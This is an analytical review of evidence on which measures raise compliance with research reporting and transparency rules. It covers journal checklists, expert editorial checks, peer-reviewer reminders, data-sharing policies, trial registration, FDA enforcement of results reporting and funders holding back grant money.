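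Few experiments have tested which changes improve adherence. In *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines* (2019), Blanco, Altman and colleagues looked for every attempt to raise adherence in health research up to March 2017. They found 31 kinds of intervention, of which researchers had evaluated only 11. Four of the 90 publications that reported these evaluations were randomised trials. The field is also small. Members of the review team had co-written 25 of the 109 publications they included, so the people who test an intervention have often helped to design it or the guideline behind it. Several more trials have come out since, and their results mostly agree.

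### Instructions and unchecked checklists

The easiest change a journal can make is to rewrite its instructions to authors, but at the *Journal of Neurophysiology* neither this nor public criticism was enough to fix statistical reporting. An audit in 2016 publicly criticised the statistics in the journal's papers. Its publisher updated the instructions that year and again in 2018, and required or strongly encouraged several better practices. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist* describes a second audit, of 580 papers from 2019 and 2020. Of these, 60% still wrongly reported the standard error of the mean, which can make data look less scattered than they are, and 40% did not define a threshold for statistical significance. Several practices had not changed or had become worse.

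Endorsement made no visible difference in psychiatry either. *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry* reports that abstracts satisfied an average of 38.4% of the items on CONSORT's checklist for abstracts before the checklist came out and 45.4% afterwards. In the later period, the average was 45.9% in journals that endorsed CONSORT and 45.4% in those that did not.

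A journal can go further and ask every author for a completed checklist. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest test of this, known as IICARus. The trial tested adherence to ARRIVE, the guideline for animal research, at *PLOS ONE*, which was then publishing about 5,000 papers a year on live animals. Between March and June 2015, the team randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts either to normal handling or to an emailed request for an ARRIVE checklist giving the page where each item appeared. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the experiment. The journal accepted 672 of the papers, 340 in the control group and 332 in the checklist group. (The abstract gives the total as 762, apparently a typo.) Trained assessors then scored each accepted paper against ARRIVE's 38 subitems without knowing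 which group it came from.

None of the 672 papers complied fully. The median paper satisfied 39.5% of the applicable subitems in the checklist group and 36.8% in the control group. Only one subitem, the description of how the animals were kept, improved by a statistically significant margin, from 52.1% to 74.1%.

The request probably had some effect beyond that one subitem. The checklist group scored higher on 29 of the 38 subitems and lower on six, mostly by a few points. A split that uneven would be somewhat surprising if the request had no effect. The subitems are not independent of each other, which weakens this evidence, but a study that tests 38 of them at once also has trouble confirming differences this small. Four measures are especially important for judging whether an animal study is biased: random assignment, blinded assessment of the results, a calculation of the sample size,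 and an account of any animals left out. The request did not increase the number of papers that reported all four, which was five in the control group and three in the checklist group.

Reporting of animal husbandry may have improved because it is easy to add. Researchers already know their laboratory's temperature, its lighting schedule and what the mice are fed. But a researcher who never calculated a sample size can only report that no calculation was done.

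The journal also did not fully enforce its demand for a checklist. Its email told authors that their manuscript could not advance without one, and the editorial office asked a second time if none arrived, but then it let the manuscript advance anyway. Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 31 never had a checklist. Leaving out those 31 papers hardly changed the disappointing result, so the missing checklists do not explain it. The other 301 teams returned a checklist that was supposed to show where each item appeared in the paper. Nobody at the journal compared these checklists with the papers, which typically omitted more than half of the items.

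This procedure was undemanding, but manuscripts in the checklist group still spent a median of nine days in the editorial office, including the time authors took to reply, compared with six days for the others.

### Tools that help authors write

One explanation for results like these is that journals ask for a checklist too late, when authors have finished the paper and want to be done with it. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015) made this argument in *Impact of an online writing aid tool*. They added that authors often don't understand what a terse checklist item requires, and the official explanation is more than 30 pages long.

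Their remedy was COBWEB, a website with a text box for each part of a trial report's methods section. Each box appears below the relevant CONSORT item, a list of details to include and an example of good reporting. To test the tool, they gave 41 master's and doctoral students four hours to write up the methods of a real trial from its protocol. Each student had the tool for three of the section's six parts, chosen at random. Parts written with the tool scored 7.1 out of 10 for completeness, compared with 5.0 for parts written without it. The gain was largest for the description of the trial's design (8.1 compared with 2.7). The tool brought no clear gain for blinding or outcomes, where students already scored above 6 without it.

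The team also scored the reports of the same trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, and these averaged about 5.4. Students using the tool wrote more complete methods sections in an afternoon than the researchers who ran the trials had published. The comparison somewhat favors the tool, because the assessors looked for the kind of details it tells people to include and knew which texts were the published ones.

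A later study of templates for trial protocols, *Enhancing reporting through structure*, had a similar result. Master's students who used a template built around SPIRIT, the guideline for protocols, reported 8.24 of 10 core items, 1.79 more than earlier students without a template. This was a before-and-after study, so the later students may simply have been better.

A related tool did much less when tested with real authors. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, recruited 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not ask for completed checklists. When editors invited authors to revise a trial report, the letter included a link to a website. Half of the authors, chosen at random, got a checklist tailored to their kind of trial, since CONSORT has separate extensions for designs such as surgical trials and trials that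 randomise whole clinics. The other half got only a tool for drawing the flow diagram. The revised manuscripts contained 51% of the key items in the checklist group and 47% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2 to 10 percentage points).

WebCONSORT differed from COBWEB in several ways. Authors received it at the revision stage, were given a list to print out instead of boxes to fill in, and used it alone rather than in a room supervised by two researchers. Any of these differences could explain the weaker result. The late timing seems the most likely reason, but no trial has tested timing alone.

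Journals and authors in the WebCONSORT trial also had trouble identifying which guidelines applied to a manuscript. Of the 324 manuscripts randomised, 127 were left out of the analysis, mostly because they did not report a randomised trial, although the journals had invited their authors believing that they did. Among the rest, more than a fifth of authors chose the wrong CONSORT extension or missed one that applied. Any standard with separate versions for different kinds of test faces the same difficulty, because people have to recognise which version applies before they can follow it.

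### Asking peer reviewers to check

Peer reviewers already read the whole manuscript, so it would be convenient to have them check it against the reporting guideline too. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) tested this in two randomised trials, one on trial reports at seven journals, including the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, and one on trial protocols at *BMJ Open*. Each reviewer in the intervention groups received an email that listed the ten most important and poorly reported items, briefly explained each one, and asked the reviewer to check them and request whatever was missing.

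The email to reviewers made no detectable difference. The 243 published trial reports contained 69.3% of the ten items if the reviewers had received the email and 66.6% if they had not. For the 178 published protocols, which had plenty of room for improvement, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. The trials' confidence intervals rule out gains of more than about eight percentage points for reports and six for protocols.

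Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers may not want another task, and that they often know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do. They add that authors may have ignored reviewers' requests for the missing items, but their data could not show whether this happened.

Two other trials fit this pattern. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) tested two changes in one experiment at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*. Adding a statistician to the reviewers improved the papers, but suggesting that the clinical reviewers use a checklist did not. In a trial cited by Speich and colleagues, researchers looked up each study's registered primary outcome and sent it to the reviewers. This did not make the published outcomes match the registered ones more often.

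### Adding a reader who knows the guideline

After their first results, the team at *Medicina Clínica* stopped relying on the usual reviewers. *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011) randomised 92 papers that the editors already considered suitable for publication. All received ordinary reviews, and 51 also received a review from a senior statistician, who used the relevant guideline to list what was missing and made 13 or 14 suggestions per paper.

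Three junior statisticians then rated the papers' overall quality on a five-point scale. Between the first and final versions, 43% of the papers with the extra review improved, compared with 20% of the others. The trial's main measure, the average gain in quality, was a quarter of a point higher with the extra review, but the confidence interval just included zero. Four papers in the control group also got the extra review by mistake. When the team grouped papers by the reviews each had actually received, the difference became statistically significant, but that analysis loses some of randomisation's protection against bias.

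This result was encouraging but not decisive. Researchers revising their papers also followed the guideline-based suggestions less closely than those from ordinary reviewers. Cobo and colleagues took this as a sign that high methodological standards are hard to meet at the end of a project if nobody considered them at the start. That is plausible for requests such as justifying the number of patients in the study, but less convincing for a request to give the dates of data collection.

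The clearest evidence that checking papers improves adherence comes from a very small trial at *BMJ Open*. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) covered 24 reports of randomised trials that the journal had sent out for peer review. A doctoral student who knew CONSORT well checked 12 of them against eight core items, using the authors' own checklist to find the relevant passages. He wrote a list of precise requests for each paper. For instance, if a paper said only that the trial was "double-blind", he asked who exactly had not known which treatment the patients received. The handling editor sent the list to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

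Final scores averaged 7.01 of the eight items for papers in the intervention group and 5.68 for control papers. After adjustment for starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58). Nine papers in each group reached the revision stage. In the intervention group, six reached the maximum score and two more improved. In the control group, three improved slightly, and the only paper with the maximum score had started with it.

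All 24 manuscripts had a completed CONSORT checklist, because the trial excluded those without one. Even so, they initially included fewer than five of the eight items on average. Both groups had completed the checklist, but somebody compared it with the manuscript in only one group, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of that step, which was missing at *PLOS ONE*.

The trial had only 24 papers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The journal rejected six papers, three from each group, so the team had to assign them final scores. It used eight minus the starting score, reasoning that an editor who rejects a badly reported trial has done something right. This rule is odd because it gives the worst papers the best scores. The result does not depend on it, though, and the difference among the 18 revised papers was larger, at 1.75 items. The effect disappears only if the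 three rejected intervention papers would not have improved at all and the three rejected control papers would have become perfect. That is very unlikely, since no control paper became perfect during the trial. A more serious limitation is that one enthusiastic specialist did all the checking at a single journal.

The checker may not need to be so specialised. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports that early-career researchers with some training and an online tool spotted inadequate reporting in trial reports more accurately than the journals' usual process did. The study covered about 120 trials but did not test whether authors then corrected the reporting.

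### Journals that enforced a guideline

Some journals have made checking part of their normal procedure. At the *American Journal of Orthodontics and Dentofacial Orthopedics*, an associate editor compared each trial report with CONSORT and returned it to the authors as often as necessary before it could move on. Compliance then became perfect for 33 of 37 items, according to the scoping review by Blanco and colleagues. No other result in this literature comes close. High compliance is to be expected when a paper cannot proceed until it complies, but this evidence comes from an observational study of one specialist journal with a committed editor.

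A comparison of five leading medical journals gives a better idea of what would have happened without enforcement. In 2008 the CONSORT group published a checklist for abstracts, which matter because many doctors read only the abstract. *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The Lancet* adopted a policy of actively applying the checklist. The *BMJ* mentioned it in its instructions but did nothing to apply it, and *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* did not mention it.

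In a 2012 *BMJ* study, Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues counted how many of nine previously rare items appeared in each of 955 abstracts from these journals. They projected the trend from before 2008 forward and compared it with the later counts, a design known as an interrupted time series. At the two journals with an active policy, the average rose immediately by 1.5 items. After 23 months it was 5.4, about 50% above the projection. The other three journals showed no such increase. *Editors’ implementation of CONSORT guidelines* (2013), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, concluded that passively spreading information about the guideline was generally ineffective.

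The journals chose their own policies, so this was not a randomised comparison. But a journal that was already better than the others would have been better before 2008 too, and a sudden jump at the time of the new policy is hard to explain except as an effect of that policy.

The benefit does not seem to have spread to things the editors weren't checking. COMPare, the Oxford study of switched outcomes, examined the same five journals in late 2015. It found that *Annals* and *The Lancet* reported planned primary outcomes less reliably than the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had ignored the checklist for abstracts. The sample is too small to show that enforcement made anything worse, but it doesn't support the idea that enforcing one guideline makes a journal more careful in general.

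From May 2013, the *Nature* journals required life sciences authors to complete a checklist while revising their papers, which was more than a request but less than full enforcement. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares 223 articles from before the change with 225 from after it, and both groups with similar articles in other journals. Its main measure was whether an article reported all four of the safeguards against bias that almost no *PLOS ONE* paper reported in full. Among the *Nature* articles on live animals, the share that did so rose from zero to about 16%, while it stayed close to zero in the other journals.

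A mandatory checklist thus appears to have worked at *Nature* but failed at *PLOS ONE*. Hair and colleagues, whose team included people who worked on both studies, point out that *Nature*'s checklist was part of an organisation-wide effort with substantial involvement by editors, while *PLOS ONE* only sent an email about selected manuscripts. The stage at which a journal requires the checklist may also matter, because authors revising a paper for *Nature* are close to a publication that could make their careers and will do a good deal to avoid losing it. However, the *Nature* study was not randomised, and the journals relaxed their length limits for methods sections at about the same time, which would have made room for these details even without the checklist.

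*A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared *Nature* with *Cell* in 2013 and 2015 and also linked the checklist to better reporting. But it found no significant change in how often papers in either journal gave the sex of the animals. In the *Nature* journals, 84% of animal studies still lacked at least one of the four basic safeguards or did not mention it.

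### Sharing data: promises, rules and badges

Many journals also ask authors to share the data behind a paper. Compliance is easier to judge than the quality of a description, because an outsider can ask for the data or try to download them.

Few researchers who promise to share data on request do so. *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) describes requests for the data behind 1,792 papers that included a statement of willingness to share it. Only 14% of the requests received a reply, and 6.8% led to the data being provided. The researchers had complied with their journals' rules, which required a statement about data, but making the statement took no effort, and the journals played no part in handling the requests.

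In 2015, the psychology journal *Cognition* began requiring authors to make their data available with the paper or explain why they could not. *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (Hardwicke et al., 2018) examined 591 articles from before and after the change. The share of articles with a statement that data were available rose from 25% to 78%. Among the data sets described as available, the share that were accessible, complete and understandable enough to reuse rose from 22% to 62%. Together, these figures imply that about 5% of all articles had reusable data before the rule and about 49% did after it.

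That is a very large improvement, but about half of the articles still had no usable data. An editor can quickly see whether a paper contains a link, but checking whether the linked spreadsheet makes sense takes much longer. Hardwicke and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results of 35 articles with usable data. They succeeded for 11 without help and for another 11 with the original authors' help. For the remaining 13, at least one number could not be reproduced even with that help.

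A gentler method is to encourage data sharing with badges, small symbols that a journal prints on papers whose authors have shared their data. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell et al., 2016) examined *Psychological Science*, which introduced badges in January 2014. The share of its articles reporting open data rose from under 3% before then to 39% by the first half of 2015, while the share at comparable journals without badges hardly changed.

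Offering badges did not increase data sharing in a later experiment, although supporters of badges often cite the earlier result. *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) randomly assigned 160 papers to two equal groups. Authors in one group were offered a badge for sharing their data, while those in the other received an email without the offer. Authors in each group shared two data sets.

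The trial had too few data sets to rule out that badges double or halve the rate of sharing. It does suggest that a badge alone will not take medical researchers from almost nothing to 39%. *Psychological Science* had adopted other reforms along with badges, at a time when psychologists were arguing about whether their findings could be trusted, and some researchers may have sent their papers there because they already believed in open data. Medical researchers also have to protect patients' privacy. Badges may well help in a community that already wants to share, but much of the increase in the before-and-after study would probably have happened without them.

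### What the successful changes had in common

The studies of reporting guidelines used different scales, but most of their results convert roughly into the share of checklist items that a paper reports.

| Change | Who compared the text with the guideline? | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to reviewers of protocols (Speich and colleagues) | Peer reviewers, if they chose to | 0.5 |
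| Reminder to reviewers of trial reports (Speich and colleagues) | Peer reviewers, if they chose to | 2.7 |
| ARRIVE checklist at submission (Hair and colleagues) | Nobody | 2.7 |
| Tailored CONSORT checklist at revision (Hopewell and colleagues) | Nobody | 4 |
| Active policy on abstracts at two journals | Journal editors | 17 |
| Expert check at *BMJ Open* (Blanco and colleagues) | A specialist in CONSORT | 18 |
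| Template for students' protocols (*Enhancing reporting through structure*) | Nobody | 18 |
| Writing tool for students (Barnes and colleagues) | Nobody | 21 |

The gains were either at most 4 points or at least 17. (The figure for the ARRIVE checklist is a difference between medians, and the one for abstracts is the immediate increase.) The length of the checklists does not explain this gap on its own. The successful studies looked at only a handful of items, while IICARus looked at 38 subitems. But the reminders to reviewers covered just ten items, and the WebCONSORT trial scored ten plus a few for each extension, and both produced small gains.

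The successful changes to how journals handled submitted papers gave someone with the right knowledge a clear duty to compare the text with the guideline. That person told the authors exactly which details were missing, with the backing of an editor who had not yet accepted the paper. In IICARus nobody made the comparison, and in the reminder trials the people who were supposed to make it were volunteers with other work.

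The trials don't separate the effect of the information from that of the implied threat, because authors who submitted to *BMJ Open* got both in the same letter. Information alone must have some effect, since the students who used COBWEB faced no penalty for ignoring it. But they were writing from scratch, and answering the prompts was the easiest way to fill the box. Authors with a finished manuscript have to reopen it to make changes, and they have no reason to do that if nobody reads the form.

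A self-completed checklist therefore seems unlikely to get developers to follow a standard for evaluating AI agents unless somebody competent checks their answers against the report. A template that developers fill in while writing the report might work better, at least for those willing to use it.

### What checking costs

Checking a paper takes between an hour and an hour and a half. The specialist at *BMJ Open* took an average of 87 minutes to check eight items, though the time varied considerably between papers. The statistician at *Medicina Clínica* spent about 28 minutes reading each paper and 41 drafting the review. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, 87 minutes costs about $73, which is small compared with the cost of a clinical trial.

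If *PLOS ONE* had spent 87 minutes on each of the 5,000 animal studies it published in a year, it would have needed 7,250 hours, or between four and five full-time employees. Checking papers when they go out to reviewers, as *BMJ Open* did, would take longer, because the journal later rejects many of them. In IICARus, 1,269 manuscripts remained at that stage, and the journal accepted 672. At that ratio, *PLOS ONE* would have needed eight or nine employees. Checking all of ARRIVE would take longer still, because it has many more than eight items.

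In *A survey exploring biomedical editors' perceptions of editorial interventions* (Blanco, Hren and colleagues, 2019), 24 editors rated nine possible measures to improve adherence. They considered a check by a trained editor the most effective, but one of the harder measures to introduce, mainly because of the cost and the delays. They rated requesting a completed checklist as the easiest. Most did not want to burden peer reviewers with checking, partly because they feared reviewers would then comment less on whether the research was important or new.

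Several of the editors' suggestions would reduce the work of checking. A journal could check only the manuscripts it sends out for review, limit the check to a few core items, and use the authors' checklist as an index to the paper. The journal *Trials* has gone further and built up a group of 18 specialised reviewers and editors. *The SPIRIT Checklist*, an editorial by members of this group, reports that they often find problems other reviewers have not mentioned. One of their complaints is that some checklists cite page numbers in protocols whose pages are not numbered.

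Software could reduce the work of checking papers much further. Much of that work is finding out whether a text contains a particular statement, and language models are good at that, which is why Sounack and colleagues could use one to study code sharing. A journal would still need a person to settle doubtful cases, since even trained assessors disagreed about some of the ARRIVE items. It would also need an editor willing to send the paper back.

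So far, journals have mostly chosen measures that are easy to introduce. The survey covered editors at 19 journals, whom the survey team picked because they were likely to know about the subject. Eleven of the journals asked authors for a completed checklist. At one of those eleven, a trained editor assessed how complete the report was before the first decision on the manuscript.

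## What happened when publication, funding or fines depended on compliance?

Compliance rose most when researchers stood to lose something they wanted soon, such as a publication or next year's grant money, and the body that controlled it could easily check whether they had complied. Fines of more than $10,000 a day raised compliance less, because nobody imposed them. Even the rules that worked were better at getting researchers to post a record than at getting them to post it on time or make it informative.

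These rules require researchers to register a trial, post its results or put a paper in a public archive, which is simpler than following a reporting guideline. An outsider can check in minutes whether a record exists, so compliance figures for these rules are more reliable than most adherence scores. However, none of the rules was introduced as a randomised experiment, and other things were usually changing at the same time.

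### Registering a trial in order to publish it

A trial register is a public database in which researchers describe a trial and its planned outcomes, ideally before the first participant joins. Other people can use it to find trials that never reach a journal, and to catch researchers reporting different outcomes from the ones they planned, as the Oxford study COMPare did.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* reports that researchers who began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 had to register before the first participant joined, while those with trials already under way had until 13 September 2005.

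Registrations jumped around the deadline. *The ICMJE and URM*, an article on the committee's work, cites a report by Deborah Zarin and colleagues at ClinicalTrials.gov, the US National Library of Medicine's trial registry. The registry held 13,153 trials in May 2005 and 22,714 in October, an increase of 73%.

Part of this growth was a one-off registration of older trials, since the rule also applied to trials that had started years earlier. The World Health Organization (WHO) also supported registration and set up a platform linking the world's registries. But the WHO could not penalise anyone, and the growth came within a few months of the editors' deadline, so the threat of rejection was probably the main cause.

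Registration remained common afterwards, but the editors' rule was not the only reason. A 2007 US law also requires researchers to register many drug and device trials. Trials outside that law give some idea of what journals achieve without it. *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* cites a study by Azar and colleagues of 953 such trials, published in 254 journals in 2016 and 2017. Researchers had not registered 43% of the trials in nutrition, 48% in psychology, 52% in surgery and 55% in rehabilitation. Many of those journals probably did not apply the editors' rule strictly, or at all.

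Late registration was even more common. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* found that researchers had registered 3% of trials in advance in 2009 and 21% in 2013. *When are clinical trials registered?* (Harriman and Patel, 2016) examined 108 trials published in the BMC series of journals in 2013 and found that researchers had registered 33 of them (31%) in advance. They had registered the other 75 late, so a count of registration numbers would have shown full compliance.

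Advance registration has since become more common. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* reports a rate of 64% among 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. The *BMJ* analysis cites later figures of 58.6% for rheumatology and 69% for trials from Switzerland. These samples differ too much from the earlier ones to give an exact trend, but their rates are all well above 21%. Roughly a third of trials were still registered late or not at all more than a decade after the rule took effect.

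Editors have a good reason to be lenient about late registration. Researchers can't correct it by the time they submit a paper, and if the editor rejects the paper, the results may stay unpublished, which is one of the main problems registration was meant to solve. An unregistered trial is easier to deal with because the author can register it within days, but that late entry can't prove that the researchers chose their outcomes before seeing the data.

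From the start, many registry records were incomplete or vague. Zarin and colleagues found that 66% of industry-registered trials had anything entered under "primary outcome" in May 2005 and 76% did in October, so just after the deadline sponsors were still leaving the most important field blank in about a quarter of these records. Yet the editors had warned earlier that year that they would treat a registration as inadequate if it had missing fields or "fields that contain uninformative terminology", as *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* reports. Ten years later, in the dispute over switched outcomes, the editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* were still complaining that registry entries were often vague.

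### A legal duty to post results

Registration shows that a trial exists, but readers also need its results. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials (the companies, universities, agencies or people legally responsible) to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last participant's final check for the main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, can fine sponsors that fail to comply.

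For a decade, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A detailed rule that took effect in January 2017 settled most of those arguments, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) searched the whole registry and found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of them, and either on time or late for 63.8%.

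These rates are higher than before the rule. A 2015 study by Anderson and colleagues, cited by DeVito and colleagues, found that sponsors had posted results within a year for 13.4% of trials and at any time for 38.3%. The increase is probably smaller than it looks, because Anderson and colleagues had to guess which trials the law covered and included some that it did not. DeVito and colleagues were right that progress had stalled, as the share posted on time had been flat since July 2018. But their conclusion that sponsors had "largely ignored" the rule is a bit harsh, since nearly two thirds of the trials had results.

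The deadline did affect behaviour. Sponsors submitted many more results as it approached, and the median delay was 424 days, only 59 days over the limit. After adjustment for other differences, companies had about three times the odds of posting on time that universities and hospitals had. The US government had the worst record, with 31.4% posted on time.

Suppression by companies is probably not the main reason trial results go missing, although FDA Commissioner Marty Makary has accused companies of suppressing unfavourable ones. Companies did no worse than universities, which have no share price to protect. The odds of posting results on time were about 12 times as high for the sponsors that had registered the most trials as for those that had registered the fewest, which suggests that experienced staff matter a great deal. Wicks and Clissold, who are lawyers in this field, write in *Results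 May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026) that they mostly see missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible, and sometimes a sponsor that no longer exists. Some companies may still be hiding results, since company trials that missed the deadline were more likely than other late trials to stay unreported.

### How the FDA has used its powers

The FDA first sends the sponsor a warning letter, called a Pre-Notice. If the sponsor doesn't respond adequately, the FDA can issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor 30 days to fix the problem. After that, it can seek a fine. As of April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 warning letters since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to Wicks and Clissold. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties listed no fines as of July.

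By 2025 the maximum fine for reporting results late was $14,724 per trial per day, or about $5.4 million for a year's delay. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September 2019. But the FDA has imposed no fines since 2007, so a sponsor can reasonably expect to pay close to nothing.

A campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, petitioned the FDA to do more. The FDA (2024) replied that it must prove each violation and give the sponsor a hearing before an administrative law judge, and that the sponsor can then appeal twice. It also said that no software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so its staff have to check by hand, partly in confidential files. The agency refused to commit to sending 250 warning letters a year because it wanted to use its limited staff where they would most benefit public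 health.

The argument about costs is reasonable for fines but less convincing for letters, which are cheap and seem to work very well. Ramachandran and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2021) analysed the 58 warning letters the FDA sent between 2013 and April 2021. Of these, 57 were about missing trial information, and sponsors took a median of 22 days to submit it, according to *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021). The campaign group's own analysis, *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* (Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024), found that compliance after a letter was over 90%. The FDA calls the letters "very effective".

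There was no comparison group, and the FDA chose whom to write to, so some of these sponsors might have posted their results anyway. But it is unlikely that most of them would have posted within about three weeks of a letter by coincidence. The letters may work partly because they contain a threat. They may also make posting the results somebody's job, which would fit Wicks and Clissold's account of why results go missing.

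Few sponsors get a warning letter. The figures above imply that the FDA sent about 174 between April 2021 and April 2026, or 35 a year. In March 2026 it identified more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not cleared the registry's quality review. At that rate, a trial on the list had about a 1% chance of getting a letter in a given year. Ramachandran and colleagues found no letters to federal agencies, which had the worst compliance record.

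### Where the law stands in 2026

The FDA has become somewhat more active this year. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about those 3,000 trials. The FDA (2026) said 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry, and described the reminders as an extra step before it considered further action. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). No fine appears to have followed.

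In 2019, 36% of covered trials had no results, so reporting may have improved modestly. The two figures are hard to compare because the FDA used its own method and did not specify the period. A court ruling in February 2020 also extended the duty to report results to more trials that had ended before the 2017 rule. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that results of studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 took more than a year on average to appear. The law did not cover all of those studies, but they concerned products that patients were taking.

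European countries have had much the same experience. A 2018 audit by the Oxford group found that sponsors had posted 49.5% of the results due on the European register. Pkhakadze, in *Key Finding* (November 2026), put the share posted within the legal time limit at 48% and reported that the European Medicines Agency was introducing new enforcement measures. Sponsors there can face fines too, but Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) describes them as rare. For trials completed in France in 2021, private sponsors had posted 69% of results in registries within three years, and public sponsors had posted 21%.

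### Holding back grant money

The effect of each stage of pressure is clearer in the public access policy of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Researchers must put a copy of any paper from NIH-funded research in PubMed Central, a free online archive. The NIH first asked them to do this, then required it, and later began delaying funding when researchers didn't comply.

| Stage | Date | Share of papers in the archive |
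|---|---|---|
| Request | May 2005 to December 2007 | 19% |
| Requirement, from April 2008 | End of 2008 | 49% |
| | End of 2009 | 70% |
| | 2012 | 75% |
| Delayed payments, from July 2013 | April 2014 | 82% |

The figures up to 2012 come from Poynder (2012), a journalist who compiled them from documents NIH sent him, and the last comes from Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don't comply with open access policy* (2014). A notice in the Federal Register (2009) gives a slightly higher estimate for the start of the requirement, 56% of papers a month between April and August 2008. It also estimates that NIH funding leads to about 80,000 papers a year. On that basis, the request brought in about 15,000 papers a year, the requirement raised this to 60,000, and the delays added nearly 6,000.

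NIH also made compliance easier by running an awareness campaign, working with universities and publishers, and building tools for finding the archive's identification numbers. These efforts must account for some of the rise between 2008 and 2012. But the rate more than doubled within months of the request becoming a requirement, and an awareness campaign alone is unlikely to have caused that.

NIH delayed awards through the yearly progress report, which a researcher with a grant lasting several years has to file before NIH releases the next year's money. The report lists the papers from the grant, and new software marked each one as compliant or not. NIH's *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* explains that if a paper was not compliant, staff would email the lead researcher and the university's business official that the award would be delayed until they sent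 evidence of compliance or a satisfactory explanation. According to *Progress Reports and the Public Access Policy* (2013), a page from NIGMS, one of NIH's institutes, this applied to awards starting on or after 1 July 2013.

NIH often delayed yearly grant awards when researchers had not deposited their manuscripts as required. The University of Maryland told its researchers that noncompliance had delayed about 20% of these awards. When the delays began, *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (Price, 2013) relayed a report from *Nature* that deposits were surging.

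The delays may not have caused the whole rise from 75% to 82%. Compliance had already been growing by about two percentage points a year since the end of 2009. If that growth had continued, compliance would have reached about 79% by April 2014, so the delays would account for only three points. They probably added somewhat more than that, because growth usually slows as compliance gets closer to 100% and the last researchers to comply tend to be the hardest to persuade.

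The Wellcome Trust, a large British charity that funds medical research, started with lower compliance. It withheld 63 grant payments in a year, and compliance with its open-access policy rose from 55% in March 2012 to 69% in April 2014. This is also a before-and-after comparison without a control group. Still, compliance rose at both funders after they began withholding money, and neither had to withhold it from most of its researchers.

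The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) similarly holds back a project's last payment until the researchers deliver their final report. It also publishes the reports of its main programmes in its own journals, so a team with a dull or negative result doesn't have to find an editor who wants it. Nearly all completed projects in its programme for evaluating treatments have led to a published report. It is hard to say how much the payment rule contributes, because there is no good figure from before it and the journals remove one of the main obstacles to publication. Either way, the arrangement is well designed, because the funder decides whether the report is acceptable and doesn't have to go to court to keep money it hasn't yet paid.

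### Naming the institutions

Publicizing compliance records costs much less than imposing fines, and outsiders can do it without anyone's permission. In *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015), the Oxford researcher Ben Goldacre argued for regular public audits to show who was withholding trial results, and for holding individuals to account. The US health news site STAT published the compliance figures of 40 named institutions. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 follow-up report that found large gains in compliance at the same institutions.

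Goldacre's group at the Bennett Institute runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that ranks sponsors, lists each trial whose results are overdue under US law and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. The group was still updating it in November 2026. Its effect on the overall reporting rate is doubtful. The group had described the tool publicly in 2018, and the share of results posted on time stayed flat from July of that year until at least September 2019. Most sponsors have only a few trials and, unlike a famous university on a list of 40, attract no attention from journalists.

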